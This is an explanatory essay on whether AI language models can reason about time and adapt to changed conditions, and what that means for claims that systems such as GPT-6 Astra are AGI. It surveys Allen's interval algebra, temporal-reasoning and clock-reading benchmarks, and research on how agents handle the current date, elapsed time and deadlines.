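# Whether AI systems can reason about time and adapt to new conditions as people do, and what follows for claims of artificial general intelligence

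## The argument and the background it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, though definitions differ. Researchers have argued for years over whether any system qualifies, and the argument intensified when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra is a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, train further to answer questions, reason and act. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era".

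Brockman's other remarks were more guarded. He thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and said that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once expected, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack, as quoted by the technology writer Siegler. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman as claiming that people may later date an era from about now, rather than reporting that Astra passed a test. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter and wrote that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied by asking whether Huang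 had a financial incentive to declare it.

The claim predates Astra. Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived. Their reason was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. A commentary in Nature made a similar case in early 2026, which Salvaggio (2026) disputed in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*.

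Those who denied or doubted that Astra was AGI gave different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he expected people to find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. In the same article, Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that AGI has no definition stable enough to judge Astra by. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term AGI early, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than today's models do. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose puzzle games Astra had just almost completely solved, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

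### Two arguments about time and change

One family of objections concerns time and change. Critics point out that people keep track of when things happen, notice that circumstances have shifted, and adjust what they learned earlier to fit. They hold that AI systems do this badly. In its weaker form the argument runs:

1. A system is generally intelligent only if it can reason about time, and adapt patterns from the past to changed conditions, about as well as people can.
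2. Current AI systems do these things worse than people.
3. Therefore current AI systems are not AGI.

The stronger argument keeps those three lines and adds two:

4. Present methods, chiefly the training of ever larger language models on text, cannot close the gap.
5. Therefore present methods will not produce AGI.

A critic can accept the first three lines without having an opinion on the fourth. Different evidence would also count against each argument. One new model could make premise 2 false, but premise 4 covers models that nobody has built yet.

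The numbered argument combines claims that several writers make separately. For premise 1, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the people who introduced the term AGI meant flexible competence across many environments, including the ability to adapt and to transfer skills to new situations. They see no evidence that any system has met that standard. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* reports that Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, asked in a 2022 position paper why people can act well in situations they have never encountered. LeCun later left Meta to build systems with persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world.

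Marcus's argument about time in particular rests on what he calls a world model. His June 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, defines this as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of entities in some slice of the world. His main example is chess. An ordinary chess program stores which piece stands on which square and updates the record after every move. A language model is trained on the rules and the records of a great many games, but according to Marcus, no one can point to such a representation of the board inside it. He reports that the computer scientist Mathieu Acher could force an illegal move from o3, then one of OpenAI's newer reasoning models, after as few as four moves.

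Marcus considers time a harder case of the same problem. "Without a proper model, you can't possibly reliably reason about time," he wrote in *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. He had asked GPT-5 for an illustrated list of Canadian prime ministers, and its dates had William Lyon Mackenzie King dying before he was born. A system with even a simple model of a human life, he argues, could have caught the mistake. A system without such a model might still answer many questions about time correctly, but only superficially. The concern goes back at least to Marcus's 2019 book with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, which urged the field to give priority to time, space and causality, three notions that Kant had treated as fundamental.

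Marcus also defends something close to premise 4, as the words "never will be" in his title suggest. In an October 2025 talk, he said that scaling, or improving models by adding data and computing power, had already begun to yield smaller gains, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. Although he objects to this method, he does not reject the goal of AGI. In December 2025 he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for AGI and thought that AGI could still deliver what they had not, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

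Marcus softened his position somewhat on the day Astra launched. He had campaigned for nearly a decade for AI that uses symbolic world models, which are explicit records of objects and rules, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he welcomed evidence that Astra writes and manipulates such records. He wrote that the key question was how robustly it does so, and he expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. His remarks also make premise 4 harder to interpret, because a system that keeps symbolic records is not quite the kind of system he described in 2025.

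### How a language model meets time

A language model contains a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) with the token that follows, and slightly adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

Training texts come from many different dates, and developers usually shuffle them, so a recipe from 2019 may follow a court ruling from 2024. The order in which a model sees the texts therefore carries almost no information about the order of events in the world. Anything the model learns about chronology comes from the content of the texts, such as datelines, tenses and sentences that place one event before another. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Other Mind*, found that training text has a non-linear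 temporal structure, from which they think a model builds its internal picture of time.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data covers little or nothing. The data also tends to be sparse for the last months before the cutoff, because people keep writing about events for years after they happen.

Once training ends, a model's weights normally stay fixed. Every user of a given model gets the same weights, and conversations don't change them. Research on continual learning, which means gaining new skills over time without losing old ones, tries to lift this restriction. The context does change during use. It consists of the text and images that the model can take into account when it produces its next output. After the model produces a token, the software adds it to the context and runs the model again on the longer context.

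A growing context gives a model the order of tokens but not the time between them. Garikaparthi (2026) writes in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model "observes tokens, not elapsed time". The same 200 tokens of computer code might take 4 seconds to generate on a data-centre chip, 20 seconds on a home computer, or 8 seconds over a network connection, and the context would be identical. According to Garikaparthi, a model can learn from training text how long tasks take people, and a prompt can include the current time, but the model has no access to its own speed or to the time that has passed since it began an answer. It also cannot tell whether a user replied after three seconds or three months unless somebody adds a timestamp.

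Models generally have no built-in clock, but there may be exceptions. Li's *Time is the missing modality* describes a model, released by the company Thinking Machines in May 2026, that wakes every 200 milliseconds. Because its steps have a fixed length, a count of them could measure time.

People rarely use a model without a harness, the software that passes it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it keeps between steps. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists assembling prompts, providing access to tools, managing memory and recovering from errors among the harness's jobs. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop, so that it acts, receives the result and acts again.

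The choice of harness can greatly affect how a model performs on tasks that unfold over time. ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses. The standard one carried forward only the notes that Astra chose to write for itself, such as a line giving the turn number and the player's position and direction. The other preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second, so a claim about what a model can do over many steps is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used.

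### One request, and another a week later

Suppose that on Monday 2 November 2026 a tenant asks a chat service, "My landlord gave me 30 days' notice today, so when do I have to leave?" The harness first assembles a context, which consists of the system prompt followed by the tenant's question. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the user does not see, and it often includes the date. The model runs this text through its weights and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again. Many current models first write out some working, which the service may hide. In this case, the working might be that today is 2 November and November has 30 days, so the notice ends on 2 December. The model then writes the visible answer, and the computation stops.

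If the harness supplies no date, the model lacks the information to interpret "today". It may ask the tenant, or consult a calendar if the harness offers one. It may also guess, and its guess will be biased towards the period its training data covers.

On Monday 9 November the tenant returns to the same conversation and asks how many days are left. The model has done no computation on the conversation during the week since the first question. The harness sends the old exchange again with the new question at the end, and the same weights process it. If the system prompt now gives the date as 9 November, the model can subtract to get the right answer, 23 days. If it gives no date, the second question appears to follow directly on the first, and 30 still looks like a good answer.

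A less obvious problem arises when the harness replaces the old date with the new one. The tenant's original "today" then seems to refer to 9 November, which would make the deadline a week too late. The only evidence of the mistake is the earlier answer, which named 2 December, and a new conversation would not include that answer unless the harness had saved a note of it.

| Part of the system | After the first answer, 2 November | At the second request, 9 November |
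|---|---|---|
| Weights | As training left them | The same, unless the company has switched to another model |
| Training cutoff | A date in the past | The same date, now a week further back |
| Context | System prompt, first question, first answer | The same exchange plus the second question |
| Working behind the first answer | In the context while the model wrote its answer | Still there or gone, depending on the harness |
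| Current date | There if the harness supplied it | Correct only if the harness supplied it afresh |
| Trace of the week between | None yet | None, apart from any difference between dates in the context |

### Six abilities

The tenant's second question already calls on two separate abilities, counting between dates and knowing what the date is. "Reasoning about time and adapting past patterns" covers at least six, and a system or a person may be good at one and poor at another:

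- Working out dates, order and duration from a description: a patient who hears "two days after your Tuesday scan" writes the appointment down for Thursday.
- Knowing the current date and how much time has passed: a cook senses that the pasta has been boiling for about ten minutes.
- Applying past cases to changed conditions: a driver from Paris hires a car in London and mirrors the habits of a lifetime.
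- Forecasting: a café owner decides on Thursday how much bread to order for a holiday weekend.
- Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment: a hotel guest works out a strange shower by turning the taps.
- Keeping what one has learned: a new employee still knows on Friday the door code from Monday, and has not forgotten the one at home.

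## Working out dates, order and duration from a description

Temporal reasoning in the narrow sense means working out order, duration or dates from a description that already contains the facts. The tenant's deadline is such a problem once somebody supplies the date. Solving it requires rules about intervals and calendars, but not a clock or a sense of elapsed time. Marcus's example of a prime minister who died before he was born is another such problem, since the two dates alone show the mistake. This is the easiest of the six abilities to test, because a program can generate both the questions and their answers.

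### Allen's interval algebra

Many recent tests build on a system that the computer scientist James Allen described in *Maintaining Knowledge about Temporal Intervals* (1983). Allen wanted computers to store facts such as that a letter arrived while John was away. A speaker can know this without knowing the date of either event, but a database that files every fact under a date cannot store it. Allen therefore recorded relations between stretches of time, or intervals.

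Allen preferred intervals to instants. Suppose someone switches on a light, and a single instant divides the dark period from the lit one. If the instant belongs to both periods, the light is on and off at once. If it belongs to neither, the light is neither on nor off. He avoided this problem by letting one interval meet the next directly.

Two intervals can stand in thirteen relations. The table compares an interval X with an interval Y that runs from 3 to 6.

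| Relation of X to Y | Condition | Example of X | Relation of Y to X |
|---|---|---|---|
| before | X ends before Y starts | 1–2 | after |
| meets | X ends exactly when Y starts | 1–3 | met by |
| overlaps | X starts first, and ends partway through Y | 1–4 | overlapped by |
| starts | both start together, X ends first | 3–5 | started by |
| during | X starts later and ends earlier than Y | 4–5 | contains |
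| finishes | X starts later, both end together | 4–6 | finished by |
| equals | both start together and end together | 3–6 | equals |

These 13 relations cover every case. X can begin before Y, at Y's start, during Y, at Y's end or after Y, and it can end in any of the same five places, as long as it doesn't end before it begins. That makes 15 combinations. In two of them X would have no length, because it would both begin and end at Y's start or at Y's end, so 13 remain.

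Allen then worked out what follows when two relations share an interval, an operation called composition. If a meeting takes place during a conference, and the conference is before a holiday, then the meeting is before the holiday. Often the result is less definite. Suppose that A overlaps B and B overlaps C. Three relations between A and C are possible:

- A runs from 1 to 4, B from 3 to 6 and C from 5 to 8. A ends at 4 and C starts at 5, so A is before C.
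- C starts at 4 instead, and A and B stay as they were. A ends exactly when C starts, so A meets C.
- A runs from 1 to 5, B from 3 to 7 and C from 4 to 8. A is still going when C starts, and it ends before C does, so A overlaps C.

No fourth relation can occur. A starts before B and B starts before C, so A starts before C. By the same argument, A ends before C ends. The relation between A and C therefore depends only on whether A ends before, at or after C's start.

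Allen's program keeps a network in which each pair of intervals has a list of the relations still possible between them. When a new fact shortens one list, the program composes the shorter list with the lists for every third interval, removes any relations that have become impossible, and repeats the process for any other list that shrinks, a method called constraint propagation. In the example, the list for A and C contained "before", "meets" and "overlaps". If someone adds that A and C neither share any time nor touch, only "before" and "after" are allowed. Only "before" is on both lists, so the program records that A is before C and checks whether this rules out other relations in the network.

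Because the procedure compares three intervals at a time, it can miss contradictions that appear only among four or more. Finding every consequence is NP-hard, so nobody has a method that is fast in all cases. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly, from 13 for two intervals to 409 for three and 23,917 for four. Allen wanted to capture the inferences people make effortlessly while following a conversation or a story, and he set aside the long chains of reasoning that a puzzle might require. Most tests that use his relations are more like puzzles.

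### Following the rules

Test of Time (Fatemi et al., 2025) used invented facts, and real ones with the names removed, so that a model could not simply recall the answers. According to *QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026), accuracy depended heavily on how many facts a question contained, how they were connected, and even the order in which the prompt listed them. Reordering a list of facts does not change what follows from them, so this last result suggested that the models of the time were relying on something other than the relations those facts described.

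Cohn and Blackwell published a test of their own in May 2026. It covers nine systems of relations, six for space and three for time, including Allen's. Each prompt defines the relations and poses one question, which requires the model to reverse a relation, compose two relations, or list the relations that X and Y could pass into next if one of them gradually moved or stretched. An answer counts only if it names exactly the right relations. The test has 195 questions on Allen's algebra, 169 of them about composition.

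Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models, the newest from December 2025. GPT-5.2, on its high reasoning setting, answered 193, 193 and 192 of the 195 questions correctly in three runs. It made one mistake in 507 attempts at composition, and its other six mistakes were about which relations come next. It also answered 660 to 664 of 675 questions correctly on a finer system of 25 relations that compares how long the intervals last. On the whole benchmark, including spatial questions, OpenAI's models improved from 6% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 92% with GPT-5.2 in about two years.

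Allen's composition table has been in print for more than forty years, so a model might have memorised it. Cohn and Blackwell tested this on o1, an OpenAI model from December 2024, by replacing the names of the relations with invented words. This generally made little difference to o1's accuracy. Accuracy did fall when they drew the relations as rows of typed characters instead of describing them in words. Recall of the published table therefore can't fully explain o1's performance, but nobody ran the same check on GPT-5.2.

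Models scored far higher when they wrote out their working. GPT-5.1, OpenAI's first model to adjust its thinking time to the question, used an average of 24 tokens per question on this benchmark, too few to work through a problem, and scored 22%. The older GPT-5 used 4,149 tokens and scored 90%, while GPT-5.2 on its default setting used 1,845 and scored 89%. A critic who tested only GPT-5.1 would have reported a reasoning failure that was absent from the models before and after it.

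### More events

Composition involves only three intervals. In *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues describe a program, published in July 2026, that generates problems of any chosen difficulty. It creates a network of events with names such as A, B and C and assigns Allen relations that don't contradict one another. It then states about half of the relations and picks a yes-or-no question, such as "Is A after B?", whose answer follows from those stated.

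The difficulty of a problem is *n*^1.75 × *w*, where *n* is the number of events and *w* is the average weight of the stated relations. The weights run from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for "overlaps" and "during", which involve more inequalities. The easiest problems have three events and two stated relations, for a difficulty of about 10. The hardest have 16 events and about 60 relations, for a difficulty of about 185 if the average weight is 1.45.

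Zhou and colleagues gave each of eight models 200 questions at each of six difficulty levels. The models had to write down their steps, and a solver checked every step against the stated facts. A response earned credit only if the answer and all the steps were right. On that measure, GPT-5-mini fell from 93.5% with three events to 72.5% with 16. At the hardest level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 75.5% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.5%. A small model with 8 billion weights fell from 46% to 15.5%.

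The final answers were much more accurate than the steps. Zhou and colleagues report separately how often a model gave the right answer after at least one faulty step, which they call spurious guessing. When those answers are counted as correct, GPT-5-mini got 87.5% of the hardest questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 97.5%. Some of those answers may well be guesses, since a yes-or-no question is easy to get right by luck. But the solver also rejects steps that are true but vague. If the facts establish that A is before C, for example, a model loses credit for writing that A is before C or meets it. For each model, the share of properly reasoned answers probably lies between the score that excludes answers with faulty steps and the score that includes them.

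Two conditions of the test also held the scores down. The models could write at most 8,192 tokens, and at the hardest level DeepSeek-R1 ran past the limit on 74 of the 200 questions. They also had no tools, because Zhou and colleagues wanted to measure what a model can deduce unaided. An agent that can run code could write a solver much like the one that marked the answers. The results therefore show that unaided deduction gets less reliable as problems grow, not that AI systems can't solve large problems about time.

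### Reading a story

In the tests so far, the prompt states each relation outright, but readers of a story usually have to work the relations out. For example, a reader may learn near the end that a job application was shortlisted in July, and must then place that event before an interview described earlier. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this in October 2026. They wrote 360 short narratives, most of them with almost no dates, and asked five models for the Allen relation between every pair of events. The median narrative has 17 events, or 136 pairs.

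The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got 45.2% of the pairs right, while a program that always answered "before" would have got 60.7%. The low score was mostly due to formatting errors. Each model had to write its answers as a large grid of symbols, and a row with one symbol too many or too few lost all its entries. When Sakhawat and colleagues recovered what they could from these rows, V4.1-Flash matched the program. On the pairs it answered in well-formed rows, it was right 75.3% of the time, while always answering "before" would have been right on 59.4% of the same pairs.

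Accuracy on those pairs again fell as the number of events grew, from 82.3% in narratives with 8 to 15 events to 68.6% in those with more than 40. The models almost never identified partial overlaps. V4.1-Flash also had trouble with flashbacks, but only when both the story and the accompanying list of events reversed the true order of a pair. It got 73.9% of those before-and-after pairs right, compared with at least 90% when either the story or the list gave the true order.

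Sakhawat and colleagues also asked whether the models misread the stories or failed to combine what they had read. A model that failed to combine relations would get A and B right, and B and C right, but get A and C wrong even though the answer followed from the other two. Only 4.4% of V4.1-Flash's errors on events two or more sentences apart fitted this pattern, and the other models' shares were lower. In most cases the model also had the intermediate relations wrong. This agrees with GPT-5.2's near-perfect record on composition and suggests that extracting relations from ordinary prose is now harder than combining them.

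The same study bears on Marcus's claim that language models lack a stable model of the world. A system that keeps track of a single timeline should not contradict itself. Each model had to describe every pair of events twice, once from each side. V4.1-Flash gave incompatible descriptions of only 0.3% of the pairs that it described twice, and 212 of its 242 complete timelines were free of contradiction. Qwen3.7-Flash contradicted itself on 37.6% of pairs, and only 19 of its 114 complete timelines were free of contradiction. So at least one model usually produces a coherent timeline, even if Marcus's claim holds for others. Coherence did not guarantee accuracy, since V4.1-Flash was still wrong on a quarter of the pairs it answered.

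No one has measured how well people do on these narratives. Contradictions in the answer key suggest that the task may not be trivial for them. In 32 of the 360 narratives, the annotators, who were the study's own authors, recorded that A meets B, B meets C and A meets C. These can't all be true, because if A meets B and B meets C, all of B lies between A and C, so A is before C rather than meeting it. The study also doesn't show what the strongest models can do, since GPT-6 Astra, which was a month old by then, was not among the five tested.

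### Calendar puzzles, instructions and tools

Working out dates requires calendar rules and often facts that the question doesn't give. For example, a puzzle might ask for every Thursday in November after the 20th, in the year the Berlin Wall fell. The answer is 23 and 30 November 1989. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, generated 600 puzzles of this sort in January 2026, each with one to six correct dates. In one version, the solver must know or look up a historical event. The other version gives the relevant dates, so only that version tests temporal reasoning in the narrow sense. An answer counts as correct only if it contains all the correct dates and no others.

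GPT-5 was the best of the 13 models, all from 2025. The table gives its results without tools, beside those of GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering.

| Version of the puzzle | Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical event | Standard | 35.2% | 55.3% |
| Historical event | With detailed reasoning instructions | 25.3% | 47.3% |
| Dates spelled out | Standard | 63.0% | 84.7% |
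| Dates spelled out | With detailed reasoning instructions | 53.5% | 77.7% |

Much of what looks like weak reasoning in the historical version is a failure to recall or use a fact, since spelling out the dates raised GPT-5's score by 29 points. The detailed instructions made both models worse. This is consistent with the benefit of working through problems seen in QSTRBench, because the standard prompt already told models to think step by step, and the longer one added directions on how. Built-in extended reasoning did help, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring 36.7% on the historical version in its reasoning mode and 30.5% without it.

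Web search improved scores on the historical version, but they nearly always stayed below scores on puzzles that spelled out the dates. The models could find the facts and still fail to combine them with the calendar rules. Access to a code interpreter, which lets a model write and run programs, lowered GPT-5's score on the historical version whether or not it could search. GPT-4.1 gained from the interpreter when it could also search. A few lines of code can list every Thursday in November 1989, so the problem was how the models used the interpreter. Wang and Dong used standard tools and did not try to teach the models a better strategy, so their results describe what 2025 models did unprompted. Agents have improved a great deal since.

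Wang and Dong report a human accuracy of about 80%, based on one of the two authors working through 30 puzzles with a web browser. With only 30 puzzles, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and someone who helped design a test is not a typical test-taker. A fair comparison would also be with a model that had web search, not with GPT-5 working from memory.

Few of the recent text tests have good human baselines. Sakhawat and colleagues note that two broad benchmarks from 2024, TimeBench and TRAM, found people clearly ahead on order, duration and date arithmetic. Premise 2 of the argument, that AI systems do these things worse than people, therefore had solid support then. But QSTRBench and the generator of Zhou and colleagues have no human scores, so the premise is now unproven for written problems, though nobody has refuted it.

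### Clock faces and calendar pages

People are still much better than AI models at reading pictures of clocks. Unlike with a written problem, the model must see where the hands point before it can reason about the time. In March 2025 the University of Edinburgh announced the results of *Lost in Time*, a study in which Saxena, Gema and Minervini showed models images of clocks and calendars. At best, the models read the clock hands correctly less than a quarter of the time. They made more mistakes when clocks had Roman numerals or stylised hands. Removing the second hand did not help, which the team took as a sign that the models had trouble finding the hands and judging their angles. The best model did better on calendars, where it got about a fifth of the date questions wrong.

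ClockBench, a test that appeared later in 2025, requires a model to read a clock or recognise that it shows an impossible time, according to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*. Further questions require it to add or subtract time, turn a hand through a given angle, or convert the time to another zone. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the best model scored 13.3% at launch, against 89.1% for people. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL led a later leaderboard with 39.4%.

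By April 2026 the top score had reached 50.6%, according to *Technical Performance*, a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The PDF edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives 50.1%. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the top-scoring model as GPT-5.4 High and puts the human score at 90.1%. The best AI score had almost quadrupled in well under a year but was still about 40 points below the human one. The AI result predates GPT-6 Astra.

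Several findings suggest that the main problem is visual perception. IPTC (2026), a research centre at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, divides clock reading into finding the hands, judging their direction and converting the result into a time. The blogger synthsentience, in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks*, reports that models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reaches the labels, but that accuracy collapses when the tip stops short. An hour hand usually stops short, so the model has to extend its line to the labels, and it often does this inaccurately. Models that read the same dial correctly when the hand is longer can evidently interpret the numbers. The blogger expects the same problem with speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges, most of which have nothing to do with time.

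The two models that appear on the ClockBench leaderboard with different amounts of reasoning both scored lower when they reasoned more. Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its "thinking" version, and GPT-5 scored 32.8% as a chat model and 11.1% on its high reasoning setting. More reasoning usually helped on the written tests. On ClockBench, it may have given the models more chances to build on an angle they had misjudged, though the success of GPT-5.4 High shows that reasoning does not always hurt performance.

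Clock-reading tests therefore show a clear gap between AI systems and a proper human baseline, but they are weak evidence about temporal reasoning. A person who cannot see a clock can still work out when a 40-minute journey will end. The gap matters for premise 1 if general intelligence must include ordinary perception, but that is a different objection from the one about time.

### Whether this is one ability

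Researchers commonly divide temporal reasoning into temporal arithmetic, such as calculating the number of days between two dates, and temporal semantics, which covers relations such as before and after. Test of Time has a separate half for each. If the division reflects real abilities, a model that improves at one set of date calculations should also improve at another.

In October 2026, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues tested this prediction in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*. They trained each of six small models separately on four sets of questions: the arithmetic and semantic halves of Test of Time, and the matching portions of TRAM, which is multiple-choice. In each round of training, a model tried several answers and the software rewarded the correct ones. After 400 rounds, they tested every trained model on all four sets.

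Averaged over the six models, training on a dataset raised scores on that dataset by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points. Scores on the other benchmark's questions of the same kind changed by −3.2 to +1.1 points. Practice on TRAM's arithmetic appeared to be an exception, because it raised scores on TRAM's semantic questions by 11.1 points, but when Abbood and colleagues inspected the answers, they found that the models had mostly learned to reply with a letter that the marking software could read. The training method is unlikely to explain the lack of transfer, because other researchers have used it on mathematics problems and seen gains carry over between benchmarks.

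To find out what the questions demand, they then had a language model, GPT-4o, rate each one on 18 scales, including several for knowledge and one each for logical and quantitative reasoning. Quantitative reasoning was the greatest demand in only 15 of 8,530 training questions, and logical reasoning in only one. Even when the researchers selected training questions for their logic or arithmetic, the models improved most in knowledge and verbal comprehension. The researchers also trained the models on 428 hard logic and mathematics problems unrelated to time. The models improved at logic and mathematics, but their average accuracy on the temporal questions changed by less than a tenth of a point.

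Abbood and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks largely reward models for remembering how time typically works. Deciding whether a wedding is likely to last four hours or four weeks, for example, takes no calculation. This conclusion can't extend to QSTRBench with invented names or the lettered events of Zhou and colleagues, where everyday knowledge is almost no help. Neither was among the nine datasets in the study. The most natural explanation for GPT-5.2's results on Allen's algebra is instead that it applied the rules in the prompt.

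The models in the main experiments were also small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters (weights), and the Qwen models had their reasoning mode switched off. A single trial with a 32-billion-parameter model gave mixed results, including a gain of 3.7 points from TRAM's arithmetic to Test of Time's. Larger models that reason at length may have a more general skill than these experiments could detect.

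Even with those limits, the finding is a reason to distrust broad claims that models can or cannot reason about time. A model's failure on clock faces or on a list of prime ministers is poor evidence of how well it can schedule, and 193 correct answers out of 195 on Allen's relations do not guarantee that it will follow a story with flashbacks. Abbood and colleagues did not put people through the same training, so it remains unclear whether human reasoning about time is any more of a single ability.

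## Knowing the current date and how much time has passed

Written problems about dates and intervals state every date and time needed to solve them. An assistant in use also has to work out three more things about its own position in time. It needs today's date to tell a tenant how many days are left. It needs the age of its last share price to answer an investor who asks about the price. When a manager wants a report by noon, it has to predict how long its own work will take.

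### The current date

Without a date in its context, a model can infer the present only from its training text. Text written in 2023 contains "in 2019 there was" far more often than "in 2019 there will", and the reverse is true for 2027, so a model trained on that text learns the tenses that were right in 2023. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used this pattern to estimate the current year implied by a model's choice of tense. It gave 13 models the words "In [year] there" and recorded the first year for which present and future verbs became more probable than past ones. On average, that year was about 10 months away from the end of the model's training data.

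When a model is asked for the current year, its answer can depend on the dates in the example conversations used to train it. After initial training on general text that ran to December 2023, two small OLMo2 models gave average answers between 2011 and 2016. They answered 2023 only after further training on example conversations. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those conversations, the retrained model answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022.

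When the system prompt includes a date, models usually state the right year, but they often still use tenses that don't fit it. A one-billion-parameter model trained with such prompts gave the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years between 1900 and 2250, but its tenses fit the target year for only 1.7% of them. Qwen3.5-27B, the most successful of the larger models, gave every year correctly and used fitting tenses for 53.3%.

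The low figures for tense make the practical problem look worse than it is, because most of the targets were decades from the cutoff and an ordinary harness would not supply them. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the small model got the stated year and the tense right. Supplying the correct date does not solve the separate problem that the model lacks information about events since its cutoff.

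### The time since an earlier event

Suppose an agent looks up a share price at 10:00 and gets £24.80. The user then asks whether £500 will buy 20 shares. At that price they cost £496, so the answer is probably yes if the user asks 20 seconds after the lookup. But if the user asks at 13:00 and the price has risen to £25.60, the shares cost £512 and the answer is no. Without timestamps, the agent receives the same text in both cases.

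Timestamps make the right answer possible, but the agent still has to check how old the price is, recognise that a share price can change in three hours, and call the price tool again. It also has to recognise when a new call is unnecessary. For example, the earlier lookup would be enough if the user had asked which stock exchange lists the company.

An agent without timestamps might try to infer how much time has passed from the amount of text. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) expresses elapsed seconds as the number of tokens multiplied by the seconds per token. The seconds per token are fairly steady for a model's own output on a given machine, but they vary widely for a user's messages, since a person can spend an hour composing six words or paste ten pages in a second.

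Wang and colleagues showed six models 300 pairs of chatbot responses and asked which response in each pair had taken longer to generate. The researchers told the models that both responses in a pair came from the same model, writing at a constant speed. The models were right between 66.8% and 91.5% of the time, mostly by comparing lengths. The researchers then added timestamps that contradicted the lengths, so that the longer response had taken less time. Qwen2.5-7B fell to 26.8%, but QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 99.2%. In early 2025, then, some models could work out a duration from timestamps, at least when the question asked for a duration.

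The user who asks about 20 shares doesn't mention duration. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built from cases like this. Its 1,864 conversations cover 76 scenarios, from stock markets to archival records, and each ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier lookup or by calling a tool again. Each conversation has three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged what the agent should do in each of the resulting 5,592 cases, and the researchers kept the 3,016 in which the judges clearly favoured one action.

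An agent's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people favoured a call and how often it refrained when they did not. Always calling the tool would score 50%, the same as guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%, a low result that was expected because nothing in the text showed how long the gap was. With a timestamp on every message, no model exceeded 65%.

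The timestamps mostly made models call tools more often, whether or not people thought a call was needed. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, which suggests that they treated the number of turns as a sign of how much time had passed. The Qwen3 models rarely considered the times they were given, and fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces contained a timestamp. People had disagreed or hesitated over nearly half of the original cases, so the test includes only those with a fairly clear answer. It also covers only models from 2025 or earlier.

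Cheng and colleagues also tried to fix the failure. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. A longer prompt with example rules considerably improved OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but helped few other models. Further training worked much better. After several small open models were trained to favour the actions that people preferred, all of them improved greatly on new scenarios. Those scenarios used the same conversation patterns as the training set, so part of the gain may not carry over to other situations. The result still suggests that ordinary training can reduce the problem.

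### Acting before a deadline

To meet a deadline, an agent must keep track of time while doing something else. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer within 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The simulation calculated how long each message took by assuming a speaking speed of 150 words per minute. The agents knew this rule, so they could have estimated much of the elapsed time by counting words.

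Two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations when they learned the time limit only at the start. When every message showed the seconds remaining, they reached a deal in 32%. They did so in at least 98% of negotiations when the limit was on the number of turns instead, so a lack of negotiating skill can't explain the failures.

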